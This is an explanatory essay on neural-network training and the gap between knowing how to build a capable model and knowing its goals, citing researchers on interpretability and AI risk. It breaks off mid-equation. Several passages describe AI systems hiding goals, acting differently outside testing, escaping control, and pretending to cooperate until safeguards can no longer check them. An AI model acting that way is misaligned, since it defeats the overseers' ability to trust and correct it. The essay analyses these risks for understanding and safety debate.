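# Knowing how to build a capable AI system and knowing what the resulting system does

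## How a model is trained, and what its makers can and cannot say about it

Modern AI systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, run on neural networks, which are large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Engineers write a program that trains the network by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until its outputs fit a large body of examples. They do not write the rules for its behaviour themselves. As a result, they know a great deal about how to make a capable system but much less about how it arrives at its answers. One prominent argument about the danger of advanced AI starts from the premise that companies can build very capable systems without understanding them.

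### The training loop

A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function (a common one turns any negative total into zero). Training changes only the weights. Each connection between units has its own weight, and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023) that the largest chatbots of the time had about a trillion connections.

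Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training then repeats one short cycle. For a language model, the program runs a passage of text, such as "the cat sat on the", through the network, which gives a probability for every possible next word. The program then computes the loss, a single number that measures how far these probabilities were from the word that actually came next. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that word, L = −ln p. If the next word was "mat" and the network gave it a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. At 0.5 the loss is about 0.7, and at 1 it is zero.

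Next the program works backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus and obtains a slope for every weight: how fast the loss would rise or fall if that one weight went up slightly. It then moves every weight a small distance downhill:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is the weight, ∂L/∂w is its slope, and η is the learning rate, a small number that the engineers choose. In one gradient step, a weight of 0.40 with a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.38. The program then repeats the process with more text, a very large number of times. Sean Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, compares the weights to shower knobs, each turned slightly in the direction that the error signal indicates.

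The slope for a given weight is a number showing that a slightly smaller weight would have made "mat" a little more likely in this passage. It doesn't show what the weight does in the network, whether it helps with grammar, rhyme or some mixture with no name. Nobody writes that down at any point, because nobody needs to know it for the next step. The blogger segyges describes the whole procedure, gradient descent, as a search in which the engineer knows the problem and knows that the search has found some solution, but doesn't know what the solution is.

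Pre-training runs this cycle over a vast amount of text. It produces a model that continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills. Engineers may show the model examples of good answers, have people rate its answers, or reward it for working through hard problems step by step to a correct solution. Fine-tuning is the general term for further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Post-training methods differ in where the error signal comes from, but they all work by making small changes to the weights, so engineers still don't learn what the individual weights do.

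In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) explain that people specify a network's architecture (which units connect to which), loss function, learning rule and optimisation method. All of that fits into a few pages of code, and a network that learns to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines. After training, the same network has millions of weights, and the information in them came from the data. People choose the data too, but only in the sense of pointing to it. Lillicrap and Kording remark that one could read out every image and label in a training set to another person, and the listener would not meaningfully understand the whole.

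Anyone who has a network's weights can print all of them, record the output of every unit, delete parts and run the network again, so the common phrase "black box" wrongly suggests that something is hidden. Lillicrap and Kording accept that this information completely describes the network's computations, but they still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

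### Recipe, theory and content

People tend to run together several sorts of knowledge under the word "understanding", and it is worth keeping them apart.

Recipe knowledge is knowing which architecture, data, training objective, optimiser and scale produce a capable model, and which tricks make them work together. Training theory is knowledge of why a recipe works. An engineer can have the recipe without the theory, just as a baker can know that dough needs to rest without knowing the chemistry. Content knowledge is knowledge of what a particular trained model computes, represents and aims at. It includes whether the model has an internal goal, meaning an outcome that its computation steers towards, which may differ from the objective the engineers used in training.

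Knowledge of how to train networks accumulates fastest because it is the most useful. Lillicrap and Kording ask the reader to imagine giving a trained image network to someone who doesn't know how learning works. That person could use it for the task it already does and little else, whereas someone who knows the learning rule, the architecture and the loss could build variants for other tasks. Lillicrap and Kording also say that when practitioners look inside a network, they mostly do so to improve its training. For example, they plot histograms of the units' activity to see whether learning has stalled, and adjust the settings if it has.

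A scheme from neuroscience shows more exactly which part is missing. David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system does and for what purpose. The algorithmic level covers how it represents information and what steps it takes with it. The implementation level covers how it physically runs. Alon Zakai, a software engineer with a doctorate in neural computation, explains the scheme with an old-fashioned chess program in a post of June 2026. At the computational level, the program's task is to pick the best move. At the implementation level, it is code in some programming language running on some processor. At the algorithmic level, it could work in many ways. It might look up memorised positions, or it might calculate ahead and score the results with rules of thumb, such as three points for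 a knight and five for a rook.

Anyone playing this program for money would want to know about the middle level. If the program looks only three moves ahead, it will miss a threat four moves away. If it relies on memorised positions, a few odd moves will lead to positions it hasn't memorised, and it will blunder. You can't learn either fact just from knowing that the program plays chess or from looking at the computer.

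The makers of a neural network know its task, because they chose the training objective, and they know its arithmetic, because they wrote it. They specified which outputs were right but not how to produce them, so they have to find out what algorithm the network learned.

### Deep Blue, where people wrote the numbers

It was once normal for the builders of an AI system to know all three levels. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the usual example. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that Deep Blue's engineers could have said exactly what every number in the program, and every number it generated, meant.

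The engineers' own description mostly supports this. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) counts 8,150 adjustable parameters in the function that scored chess positions, and about 8,000 features that the hardware could detect. It describes one table in full, for rooks on files (the columns of the board). For each side, the chip looked up an entry according to whether an enemy pawn stood on the file (two cases), how blocked the file was (four), whether the side had its own pawn there (two), how many of its rooks were free of its own pawns (three) and how close the file was to the centre (four). That makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 entries. Each entry held a value for the formation and two small flags that governed how much it counted towards king safety. A chess player could describe any of these formations in words, such as a single rook on an open central file whose far end the opponent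 has left unguarded.

The supplement slightly overstates the contrast. Campbell and colleagues set the large majority of features and weights by hand, but they also used two automated tools. One looked for features whose weights would not settle on a value, and the team then reworked several of these, including rooks on files. The other tuned the weights for pawn shelter and showed that the hand-set values had been systematically too low, so the team raised them before the 1997 match. The engineers evidently did not always know what value a weight should have, but they always knew which feature it applied to, because someone had defined the feature before any tool set its weight. A neural network's weights have no such meaning until training has finished, and may not have one even then.

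Deep Blue's engineers knew what its numbers meant, but they still could not predict its play. In its longer searches during the match, it examined an average of 126 million positions a second, far too many for a person to follow. The engineers could explain a move in chess terms afterward by tracing the search and reading the scores.

### An old distinction

Alan Turing (1950) foresaw the difference between knowing how to build a system and knowing what it does before anyone had built a learning system of any size. He estimated that a program able to pass for a human in conversation might need about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, about sixty people would need fifty years to write it. He therefore proposed writing a much smaller program, like the mind of a child, and teaching it. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what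 is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Turing contrasted this with ordinary computing, in which the programmer aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. In his account, the ignorance follows directly from the saving in labour, because nobody wrote the program that the teaching produces.

Nearly seventy years later, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), turned the same division into advice in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had built in their own knowledge of the subject, and general methods that used more computing power had overtaken them. The contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", he wrote, and researchers should build in only "meta-methods" that can find and capture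 that complexity. A researcher who follows this advice works on the recipe and leaves the content to search and learning.

Sutton cites Deep Blue as a triumph of massive search over human chess knowledge, but Campbell and colleagues, who built it, list both its search and its scoring function as critical to the win. The scoring function had thousands of hand-made features. After losing to Kasparov in 1996, the team judged the search good enough and spent most of their time until the rematch on the scoring function. Sutton's general pattern may well be right, but Deep Blue is an awkward example of it.

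Sutton advises leaving the contents of a trained network alone. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that people may be unable to understand them, and their argument is about compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, though people have tried for a long time. The world that a network learns about is full of particulars that no formula generates. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones. If a network's competence rests on millions of such facts, there may be no short description of it that still performs the task. Lillicrap and Kording report that compression methods could not readily get image-recognition networks below about 100,000 free parameters, and that people could not read even the compressed versions.

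This argument applies more strongly to facts than to procedures. A telephone directory does not compress well, but one sentence can describe how to look up a number in it. A network might likewise store a vast number of facts and use them in a way that a person could describe. The worry about advanced AI concerns how the network uses those facts and any goal that use serves. Lillicrap and Kording allow that people may one day understand such a network, and also that someone may prove this impossible.

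Hinton gave the popular version in his CBS interview. When Scott Pelley, the interviewer, objected that the technology was designed by people, Hinton answered, "No, it wasn't." He said people had designed the learning algorithm, and he compared this to designing the principle of evolution. The algorithm then interacts with data and produces complicated networks that are good at doing things, but "we don't really understand exactly how they ...". He also said, in a part that people who quote him tend to leave out, that researchers have a good rough idea of what such a system is doing, but that they stop understanding it when things get really complicated.

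Yudkowsky and Soares shorten the point to the slogan that AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Trott has used the variant "grown, not made" but has mixed feelings about it. In its favour, it conveys that people make these systems without having the control expected of makers, much as a gardener picks the soil, the seeds and the amount of water but cannot direct the growth itself. His reservation is that the metaphor leaves out what people do not understand, and why.

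Trott's own answer is that language models do things nobody explicitly trained them to do, and that researchers have no theory for predicting which abilities will come from training on word prediction. He imagines engineers adjusting a contraption of cogs and levers until it gives off the right patterns of exhaust fumes, then discovering to their surprise that it can drive. Their surprise reflects mainly a gap in training theory. They also do not know which cogs make it drive, and this is a gap in content knowledge. The metaphor of growth blurs these two gaps, although progress on one need not bring progress on the other.

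### The objection that people designed these systems

Some researchers think it is a mistake to say that nobody understands neural networks. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, a preprint from Radboud University in the Netherlands, Olivia Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) call this "mysterianism", after the view that the human mind is beyond human understanding. They judge it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to apply that view to an engineered system. They argue that people know the mechanistic structure of neural networks because they designed and built them, and that people also know what the networks are for and which mathematical function they are trained to approximate. They accept that networks behave in ways nobody can predict, but say that pendulums and databases do too, and that no one concludes that experts do not understand pendulums. They also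 say that "understanding" has no technical meaning in these claims and serves to sell AI by making it mysterious.

Zakai's post replies to this preprint and quotes two further steps in its argument. Experts understand logistic regression well, and this simple statistical method does much the same arithmetic as a single unit of a neural network, so Guest and colleagues ask what changes when there are thousands of units. They think what people really don't understand is the data that the model stores in compressed form.

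Zakai agrees that experts know the top and bottom levels, that some of the mystification is marketing, and that "it may be conscious" does not follow from "we do not know how it works". He disagrees about the middle level. A single unit can compute only a narrow class of functions and could not even pick out the legal moves in chess. But enough units arranged in more than one layer can approximate practically any function, and a large enough network run in a loop can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can. Understanding the unit is therefore not enough to know which of an enormous number of algorithms a given network uses. Similarly, physicists knew how single particles move well before statistical mechanics explained how large collections of them behave.

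He answers the point about data in a similar way. Large networks see far more text or chess games than they can store, so they have to compress, and there are many ways to compress the same material. In an example he borrows from the writer Ted Chiang, the best way to shrink a file of a million worked sums is probably to derive the rules of arithmetic and keep a calculator program instead. Reading the file of sums would not show whether a network has learned something like the calculator or a patchwork of remembered cases, because that is again a question about its algorithm.

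The results about what networks can compute in principle do not show what any trained network does in practice. Zakai acknowledges this, and says it is an open question whether training really searches the whole space of algorithms. His argument requires only that the task and the arithmetic together do not determine the algorithm, and the quoted passages do not answer that point. Guest and colleagues are right that unpredictability alone proves little, as Deep Blue also illustrates. But Deep Blue's builders knew the procedure that connected its parts to its play because they had written it. Designing a training program does not give anyone the same knowledge of the trained network. The remaining dispute is partly over a word, and Zakai accepts that Guest and colleagues use it legitimately.

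### Words for what is inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to fill in the middle level after training. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. A mechanism, in this sense, is the algorithm that a trained network carries out, in steps that a person can follow.

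Researchers describe a network's internal activity in terms of features. While a network processes an input, each unit produces a number called its activation, and a layer's activations together define a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A feature is a direction in that space that represents something, such as the presence of a curve in an image. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity, so examining units one by one gives a confusing picture of what the network represents. To address this problem, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the first one's activity as a combination of many candidate features, with only a few active at a time. These features are easier to name than individual units.

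A circuit is a set of connected features or components that performs a computation. Trott mentions the induction circuit, which researchers have found in several language models. If the current word appeared earlier in the text, this circuit predicts the word that followed it last time.

The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes a success in this field from late 2024. Language models then often claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, asked a small model the question and looked at which of its internal positions were most active around the word "bigger". Several had earlier been active on text about the attacks of 11 September, dates and Bible verses, and in a list of dates or verses 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky, who saw the demonstration,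 applauded. He also points out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program written by hand, and that knowing what millions of positions are associated with is still different from knowing everything that even one of them means.

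## The objection that progress needs ideas, and what it would have to show

The premise that companies can build very capable systems without understanding them has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, capability comes from computing power alone, so a company that runs enough chips for long enough needs no insight into anything. In the weak form, developers can make a system more capable without knowing what it aims at or how it arrives at its answers, though they may need a great deal of insight into other things, such as how to stop training from breaking down.

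The case for danger rests on the weak form. Yudkowsky and Soares give the reasoning in *Why does gradient descent matter?* (2025), another page of the online supplement to their book. Engineers who don't understand the system they have grown are much less able to shape its behaviour. When people demand a new ability, they get whatever solution mostly works, and no engineer chose it for a reason. If the solution includes a goal that conflicts with what people want, nobody knows, and a more capable system can do more harm in pursuing that goal. This reasoning applies however the company reached the capability, because the company could have had many clever ideas along the way and still know nothing about the goal.

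The weak form isn't quite enough by itself. It is a claim only about what developers can do, and in practice they might learn what is inside their systems before it matters. Ignorance of a system's goals is also dangerous only if developers have no other way to keep the system safe. People have made serious arguments about both gaps.

### The missing step

The objection is that researchers needed ideas as well as computing power to advance AI, and some of those ideas were very hard to find. Since an idea is a piece of understanding, the objection goes, the people who build the most capable systems must understand them better than the premise implies.

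Deep learning did depend on new ideas. In *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list several, including a way of scaling a network's initial weights that came six decades after neural networks were first proposed in 1943. The strong form of the premise is therefore false, and two of the best-known proponents of the risk argument say so.

It is hard to find anyone who holds the strong form of the view, that progress needs no new ideas. Even Sutton wanted researchers to look for better general methods of search and learning, which are also ideas.

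To reach the weak form, the objection needs a further assumption, the linking premise, that the ideas needed to build a capability also bring knowledge of the resulting system's mechanisms and goals. This often fails outside AI. Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, gives two examples in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope and Belrose* (2023). A breeder selects cabbages that need less water and finds that the stalks have turned an odd colour, and finding out why might take decades of research. Many drugs work although nobody knows how, even after extraordinary efforts to find out. Breeders and drug chemists know a lot, but the knowledge that got them what they wanted doesn't answer these questions.

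People in AI easily confuse knowing how to build a system with knowing what the system does. A writer for Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a large society of computer scientists, asserts that "we know exactly how deep learning works" and calls it a white box, but concedes in the same passage that we can't force the results into our familiar concepts. Both statements can be true if the first is about the training method and the second is about what training produces. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same confusion among engineers. When told that nobody understands what goes on inside an AI, a certain kind of engineer hears that nobody knows about the process of growing one. He is indignant because he has spent years learning subtle tricks for that process.

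The linking premise could hold in three ways. The ideas might specify the content, because the builders write the system's algorithm themselves, as the Deep Blue team did. They might let the builders derive the content, as an engineer can calculate from the drawings how far a bridge will sag under a lorry. Or they might let the builders read the content once the system exists, even though they couldn't say in advance what it would be. One could find out which of these holds for a particular system by asking what its builders could say about it before they examined it, and how much they learned when they did.

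### Writing the algorithm by hand

Yudkowsky once hoped that builders would have to specify the content. His essay "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", dated 7 December 2008, appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of his blog exchanges with the economist Robin Hanson. The essay opens with a conversation he remembered having with a man who thought neural networks were wonderful because they solve problems and nobody has any idea how. Yudkowsky told him that ignorance is a fact about a person's state of mind and can't make a network work better, and that it is bad not to know how your AI works.

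He then listed five popular plans for building AI. One was to buy a supercomputer that matched the brain's operations per second and run the best available neural network algorithms on it. The others were to wait for the internet to become complex enough to wake up, to type in a vast number of common-sense facts, to copy a brain part by part, and to rerun evolution with enormous computing power. He thought all five let people believe they could build an AI without understanding intelligence.

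Yudkowsky wrote that two of these plans, copying a brain and rerunning evolution, would work in the end, though the second might take a computer the size of the Moon. In a comment during the same debate, he granted more generally that people might reach AI by piling up exploratory engineering, since natural selection had built humans without any insight. But he thought that makers could know their AI was friendly only if they had built it through insight. He therefore already held the weak form of the premise in 2008. He seems to have misjudged which blind method would produce AI. The plan closest to what companies later did was to run the best neural networks of the day on large computers, and it was not one of the two he expected to work.

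One commenter in the debate pointed to self-driving cars and to helicopters that had learned stunts from human pilots. As far as he could tell, these had needed a series of excellent engineering ideas but no major conceptual breakthrough, and he expected such work to build up to human-level AI over decades. A later reader of the essay said more bluntly that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that people don't understand and that outperform the alternatives. Both meant this as a criticism of Yudkowsky, and it was a fair criticism of his research preferences. But a builder who succeeds in this way has a capable system without knowing what it does, which is what the risk argument assumes.

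Hanson replied with a different doubt, that some systems are just a mass of details and you can master them only by mastering the details. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist and whether people will find them in reasonable time are separate questions.

Azerbayev (2022) turned the first of these questions into a dialogue. Gottfried believes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the range of human intellectual ability, will require a deep breakthrough in understanding intelligence. Edmund believes that the surest way to reach AGI is to scale up large neural networks, with some smaller technical breakthroughs along the way. Gottfried points out that a child can learn what a giraffe is from one photograph, while a network needs millions of examples. Edmund replies that the child starts with a genome that evolution has been shaping for millions of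 years. Gottfried answers that, in that case, our DNA contains the finished algorithm and we can reconstruct it.

Gottfried and Edmund discover that their disagreement depends on what Azerbayev calls the legibility hypothesis, that the algorithm for general intelligence in the human genome is legible enough for a human to reverse-engineer. Gottfried gives this a probability of perhaps 95%, and Edmund perhaps 1%.

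Neither Gottfried nor Edmund has much evidence. Gottfried argues that a single programmer wrote the Python interpreter, a complex program of about a megabyte, so the whole field should be able to manage a two-gigabyte genome, of which only a small part concerns intelligence. But writing your own design is easier than deciphering someone else's, and nothing in evolution favored a design that is easy to follow. Edmund asks how likely people are to understand a program drawn at random from all programs of a given complexity. But evolution doesn't draw programs at random, so his 1% is also a guess.

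If Edmund is right, nobody will write a general intelligence by hand, and the first defence of the linking premise fails. If Gottfried is right, builders would still gain less than one might expect, because a genome largely supplies a way of learning. Someone who deciphered it would know how children come to recognise giraffes so quickly, but not what any particular adult believes or wants. This would be very advanced recipe knowledge, but the system's content would still depend on what it went on to learn.

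A few people still want the content written by hand. In the discussion of *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control*, the post's author, who campaigns for a moratorium on AI, hopes that people will design a superintelligence by hand, without any gradient descent, and understand all its inner workings. But he expects the first one to come from deep learning and its makers not to understand it.

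### Deriving the content from the recipe

The second way to defend the linking premise is to show that people who know the training method well could work out what the trained system would contain, even if no one wrote the algorithm.

In simple cases, one can predict what a system will do without running it. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns games by trial and error. If its programmers set the reward to zero for every action, it will make random moves forever. He uses the example to argue that such an algorithm will not develop kindness out of nowhere, whatever else it learns. The derivation is sound, but it only lets us predict what the system will lack.

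The derivation gets much harder with a real reward. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), wrote in 2016 that nobody had a way to make reinforcement learning carry out human wishes rather than maximise some easily calculated signal. Another researcher later objected that a reward only changes the system during training and need not become what the system tries to get. Christiano did not dispute this and said that the effects of rewards on a system's cognition were unpredictable. The programmers know the reward formula exactly because they wrote it, but the two researchers agreed that nobody could work out the resulting goal from it.

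Christiano's 2016 essay discussed "prosaic AGI", his term for a system that could replicate human behaviour but involved no qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought there was a reasonable chance, more than 10%, that people would build one. They would certainly learn which approach had worked and many details about designing and training powerful models, and they would have a real system to experiment on. He guessed that this might make alignment researchers several times more efficient, but that it would not show them how to proceed if they had no idea beforehand.

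Christiano supported this with a small calculation. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends entirely on some unknown detail of the recipe, such as a large choice about architecture, and the most likely option has probability *p*. Researchers can bet on that option now, and their work will be useful with probability *p*. Knowing the detail in advance would therefore speed them up by a factor of at most 1/*p*, which is four if *p* is one quarter. This shows that researchers can start work on alignment before they know the recipe, as Christiano wanted to establish. It doesn't show that the recipe could never contain the answer. For that, he relied on his judgement that the ideas still missing from alignment were of a different kind.

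Prosaic AGI is an easy case for someone who doubts the linking premise, because it involves so few new ideas. The disagreement between Byrnes and Dileep George is a harder test. George works on both AI and neuroscience, founded two companies in the area, and joined DeepMind in 2022 when it acquired the second. He and Byrnes both expect that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm for the most powerful future AI. George has compared the companies that build them to the makers of airships, and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers. Both think the missing ingredient might be the learning algorithm of the human cortex, which they believe is largely the same whether the cortex is handling sight, movement or language. If they are right, the objection is correct that progress needs a deep idea about how intelligence works.

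George aims to find that algorithm. Byrnes would rather George worked on something else first, because he thinks finding it will give basically no help with alignment. His reason is that the drives that make people enjoy food, dislike pain and seek friends come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the cortex learns under their influence. The builder of a brainlike AI would have to supply some equivalent of these drives. In his 2023 critique, Byrnes guesses that the relevant human drives, those behind compassion, would come to perhaps hundreds of lines of informal code, and says nobody knows what those lines are. So someone could fully understand how such a system learns and still not know what goals it would develop.

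This argument rests on one theory of the brain, which neuroscientists could reject. Byrnes also thinks some ideas can bring knowledge of goals. He believes reverse-engineering parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem would help with alignment, and is working on that himself. The linking premise might hold for ideas of that sort, but builders may not need them. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths as proof that a mind can be competent without the drives that make most people considerate, so a company could presumably build a capable system without those drives.

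### Looking inside afterwards

Even if the makers can neither specify nor predict what a system contains, they can examine it, and they have better access to it than any neuroscientist has to a brain. Soares, who is as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, counts access to the weights as a reason for hope. He thinks that, given enough time, people could probably work out what is going on inside these systems.

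Any estimate of the time needed is a guess. Byrnes asks his readers to imagine a language model that reliably answers a certain prompt with "apple". He thinks he might need decades to give a satisfying, intuitive explanation of why it doesn't answer "banana". One commenter on the post, judging by the interpretability results so far, thought researchers would have a fairly rigorous theory and set of tools for such questions in less than ten years. His estimate assumed that developers would not keep switching to architectures that work by entirely different mechanisms, which could make the earlier research irrelevant.

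The condition matters because the objection supposes that progress will come through new ideas, and a sufficiently new idea about architecture may make the old tools useless. Small improvements to a familiar design would keep more of the earlier knowledge useful.

Another commenter suggested looking at the training data instead of the mechanism. If the data contained many passages that pushed the model toward "apple", and there was a logical explanation of where those passages came from, he would consider that basically a success. For many purposes he might be right. Those passages would explain why training produced a model that answers "apple", but not how the model arrives at that answer, and one would need to know how to predict its answer to an unfamiliar prompt.

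Another problem with using readability to defend the linking premise is that the ideas that make a network capable and the ideas that make it readable usually come from separate research. Researchers apply sparse autoencoders, for instance, only after a model has been trained. Any content knowledge they gain with such tools does not come from the ideas behind the model's capability. The premise would hold in this form only if some change that made systems more capable also made them easier to read.

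Soares worries that researchers who see how a network works will probably notice wasteful parts of its design, such as work it does twice. He expects them to learn from this how to make AI significantly more capable before they learn how to align it. He made this forecast in a quick reply to an essay he admitted he had only skimmed. If he is right, more content knowledge would make the danger come sooner unless people stopped using that knowledge to build stronger systems.

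### The argument from time

Another version of the objection doesn't need the linking premise. Even if ideas about training bring no knowledge of what is inside the trained system, they may be rare. In that case, capability will advance slowly, and researchers who study trained systems may have time to catch up.

The objection can draw on Hanson's side of his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. Hanson thought they disagreed mainly about how powerful architecture is in AI and how quickly people can find insights into it. Twenty deep insights that each made a system twice as effective would together multiply its power by 2²⁰, or about a million, but Hanson judged that this would still be nowhere near enough for the sudden takeover Yudkowsky feared. He saw AI research as endless variations on a few recycled concepts. He was arguing against a single project racing ahead of everyone else, and he wrote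 before deep learning's great successes. His impression of the field's pace is therefore only of historical interest, but his question about the number and rate of insights is still a good one.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that insights are slow to come. Several of the examples in *"Obvious" Insights Take Time* look trivial in hindsight, such as replacing a complicated formula in each unit with one that turns negative numbers into zero, yet researchers took decades to find them. But Yudkowsky and Soares apply this lesson to safety, writing that you can't count on researchers to find a solution as soon as it becomes important, or within the next two years. If reading a network's goals also requires insights, these too may take decades.

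A scarcity of ideas doesn't help if it slows both fields equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous capability is five ideas away, adequate content knowledge is ten ideas away, and each field finds one idea every three years. Capability arrives in 15 years and content knowledge in 30. If ideas were twice as scarce in both fields, capability would arrive in 30 years and content knowledge in 60, so the period of ignorance would grow from 15 years to 30. The argument from time works only if capability is delayed more than the study of trained systems is. That could happen if capability had to wait for one especially difficult breakthrough while interpretability improved steadily.

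There are reasons to doubt that this will happen. As Lillicrap and Kording observed, practitioners mostly look inside networks to improve their training, so effort already favours learning how to build systems over learning what they do. Researchers may also have to relearn what systems do after each major change of architecture. A long wait for the decisive idea helps only if researchers have something like the dangerous system to study in the meantime, which they may not have.

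Byrnes and George disagree mainly about this last point. In a podcast interview, George said that as AI develops gradually, people will notice the problems it causes and adapt. Byrnes replies that gradual development can go largely unnoticed, because a new kind of algorithm performs worse than existing systems for most of that time. He notes that only a tiny fraction of researchers know about George's own work. Once the algorithm works well, companies can very quickly apply their existing chips, software and engineers to it. Byrnes thinks the time between people taking notice and catastrophic risk could be a couple of years, and might plausibly be zero.

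His scenario depends on a new algorithm overtaking language models. If the danger comes instead from larger systems similar to today's chatbots, researchers have been studying their predecessors for years, and the argument from time is stronger. But the argument then depends less on ideas being scarce, because this case assumes that no radically new idea is needed.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a scarcity of ideas to hold anyone back. They imagine inventors protesting that they can't find the simple, robust solution without a few decades of stumbling around. If that is true, and everyone may die in the meantime, Yudkowsky and Soares think people should shut the inventors down. They also want more time, but they want it to come from a decision to stop the work.

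### Control without knowing the mechanism

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose dispute a different part of the risk argument. In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", they put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They call AI systems "white boxes", which several critics took to mean that people understand what is inside. Pope later explained that he and Belrose meant instead that training acts directly on a network's insides, which makes it a better means of control than anything that works only from outside. This holds, he wrote, even if the person using the method "has no idea how the system functions internally".

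Pope and Belrose compare training an AI with bringing up a child. Parents and schools can only influence what a child sees and hears and how it is rewarded, whereas developers can adjust every weight in a network. Developers can also run the same test thousands of times, wiping the system's memory before each one so that it can't adapt to the testers. Pope and Belrose expect a network to learn human values easily, before it becomes capable of destroying civilisation. Each generation of controllable systems could then help to control the next.

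This reply accepts the weak form of the premise but denies that developers must know a system's mechanisms to make it safe. How far training shapes behaviour is an empirical question, and there is now experimental evidence on it. But part of the argument still relies on a claim about what is inside the system. As quoted in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, Pope and Belrose argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill you, gradient descent would remove the plan. The circuitry that held it could instead be improving the system's performance, so training would repurpose that circuitry. They are trying to infer something about what the system contains from how it was trained, though this is much more modest than a full account of its goals.

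*Some quick thoughts* rejects the claim flatly. Training might produce a system that pursues the intended target, or one that pursues something else that happened to correlate with it during training. If the wrong goal leads to equally good performance in training, the circuitry that serves it contributes to that performance, and gradient descent may not remove it. Pope and Belrose have a point about plans that contribute nothing, but they need a further argument to show that gradient descent would also remove goals that help produce good behaviour during training.

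Byrnes instead worries that the essay will wrongly reassure people working on other designs, though he finds many of its claims plausible for systems trained like today's language models. A human can harbour a secret desire for years, through millions of thoughts, without the brain overwriting it. A brainlike AI would also go on learning after its makers had tested it. Even reading the morning newspaper would change its weights, so the earlier experiments would be at least open to question.

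Belrose replied on the same page that the arguments don't depend on language models and apply wherever developers use this direct kind of training. She said developers can include continued learning in their experiments and see what it does in different surroundings. If it makes a system less stable, it should hurt the system's abilities as well as its good behaviour, and someone would have to explain why only the behaviour would go wrong unnoticed. Another commenter added that someone who had observed him closely for a year, with access to his thoughts, would still have a good model of him after he had read the newspaper. Byrnes conceded that the newspaper would probably do no harm. He said a better comparison was how a person's values can change over years, since he expects future systems to keep learning new subjects for as long as they are in use.

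The comments also include a careful objection to the hope that each generation of AI will control the next. The approach works if each generation can make sure that its successor really shares its aims, but it doesn't clearly work if developers can only use safeguards and monitors to stop the successor from causing a catastrophe while it does useful work. Suppose that every system smarter than people only pretends to cooperate, and stops pretending when it gets tasks that are extremely hard for people to check. The safeguards would then hold for several generations and fail once systems were given those tasks.

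Even an easy technical solution would not reassure Byrnes, because some people might not use it. That concern is about institutions, and knowing more about mechanisms wouldn't remove it either. On the technical question, his own example of drugs partly supports Pope and Belrose. Doctors prescribe medicines whose mechanism nobody knows, relying on trials to show that they are safe enough. Trials work because later patients resemble the people who took part. The critics' main worry is that a powerful AI system might behave differently in use than it did in testing, either because it has gone on learning or because it has a real opportunity to escape control, which no one could safely give it in a trial.

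## The tricks that made deep networks trainable

Researchers thought of training many-layered networks long before they could do it. According to *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, they discussed using calculus to tune parameters in 1962, applied it to networks with more than one layer in 1967 and popularised it in 1986. But nobody in the twentieth century knew how to make gradient descent work through several layers, and a programmer who tried would probably have seen the program crash because a number grew too large. The ideas that fixed this are a good first test of the linking premise, because today's systems could not exist without them.

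### Keeping the numbers in range

Take a layer in which every unit has 1,000 inputs, and ignore the fixed function for now. Each unit computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

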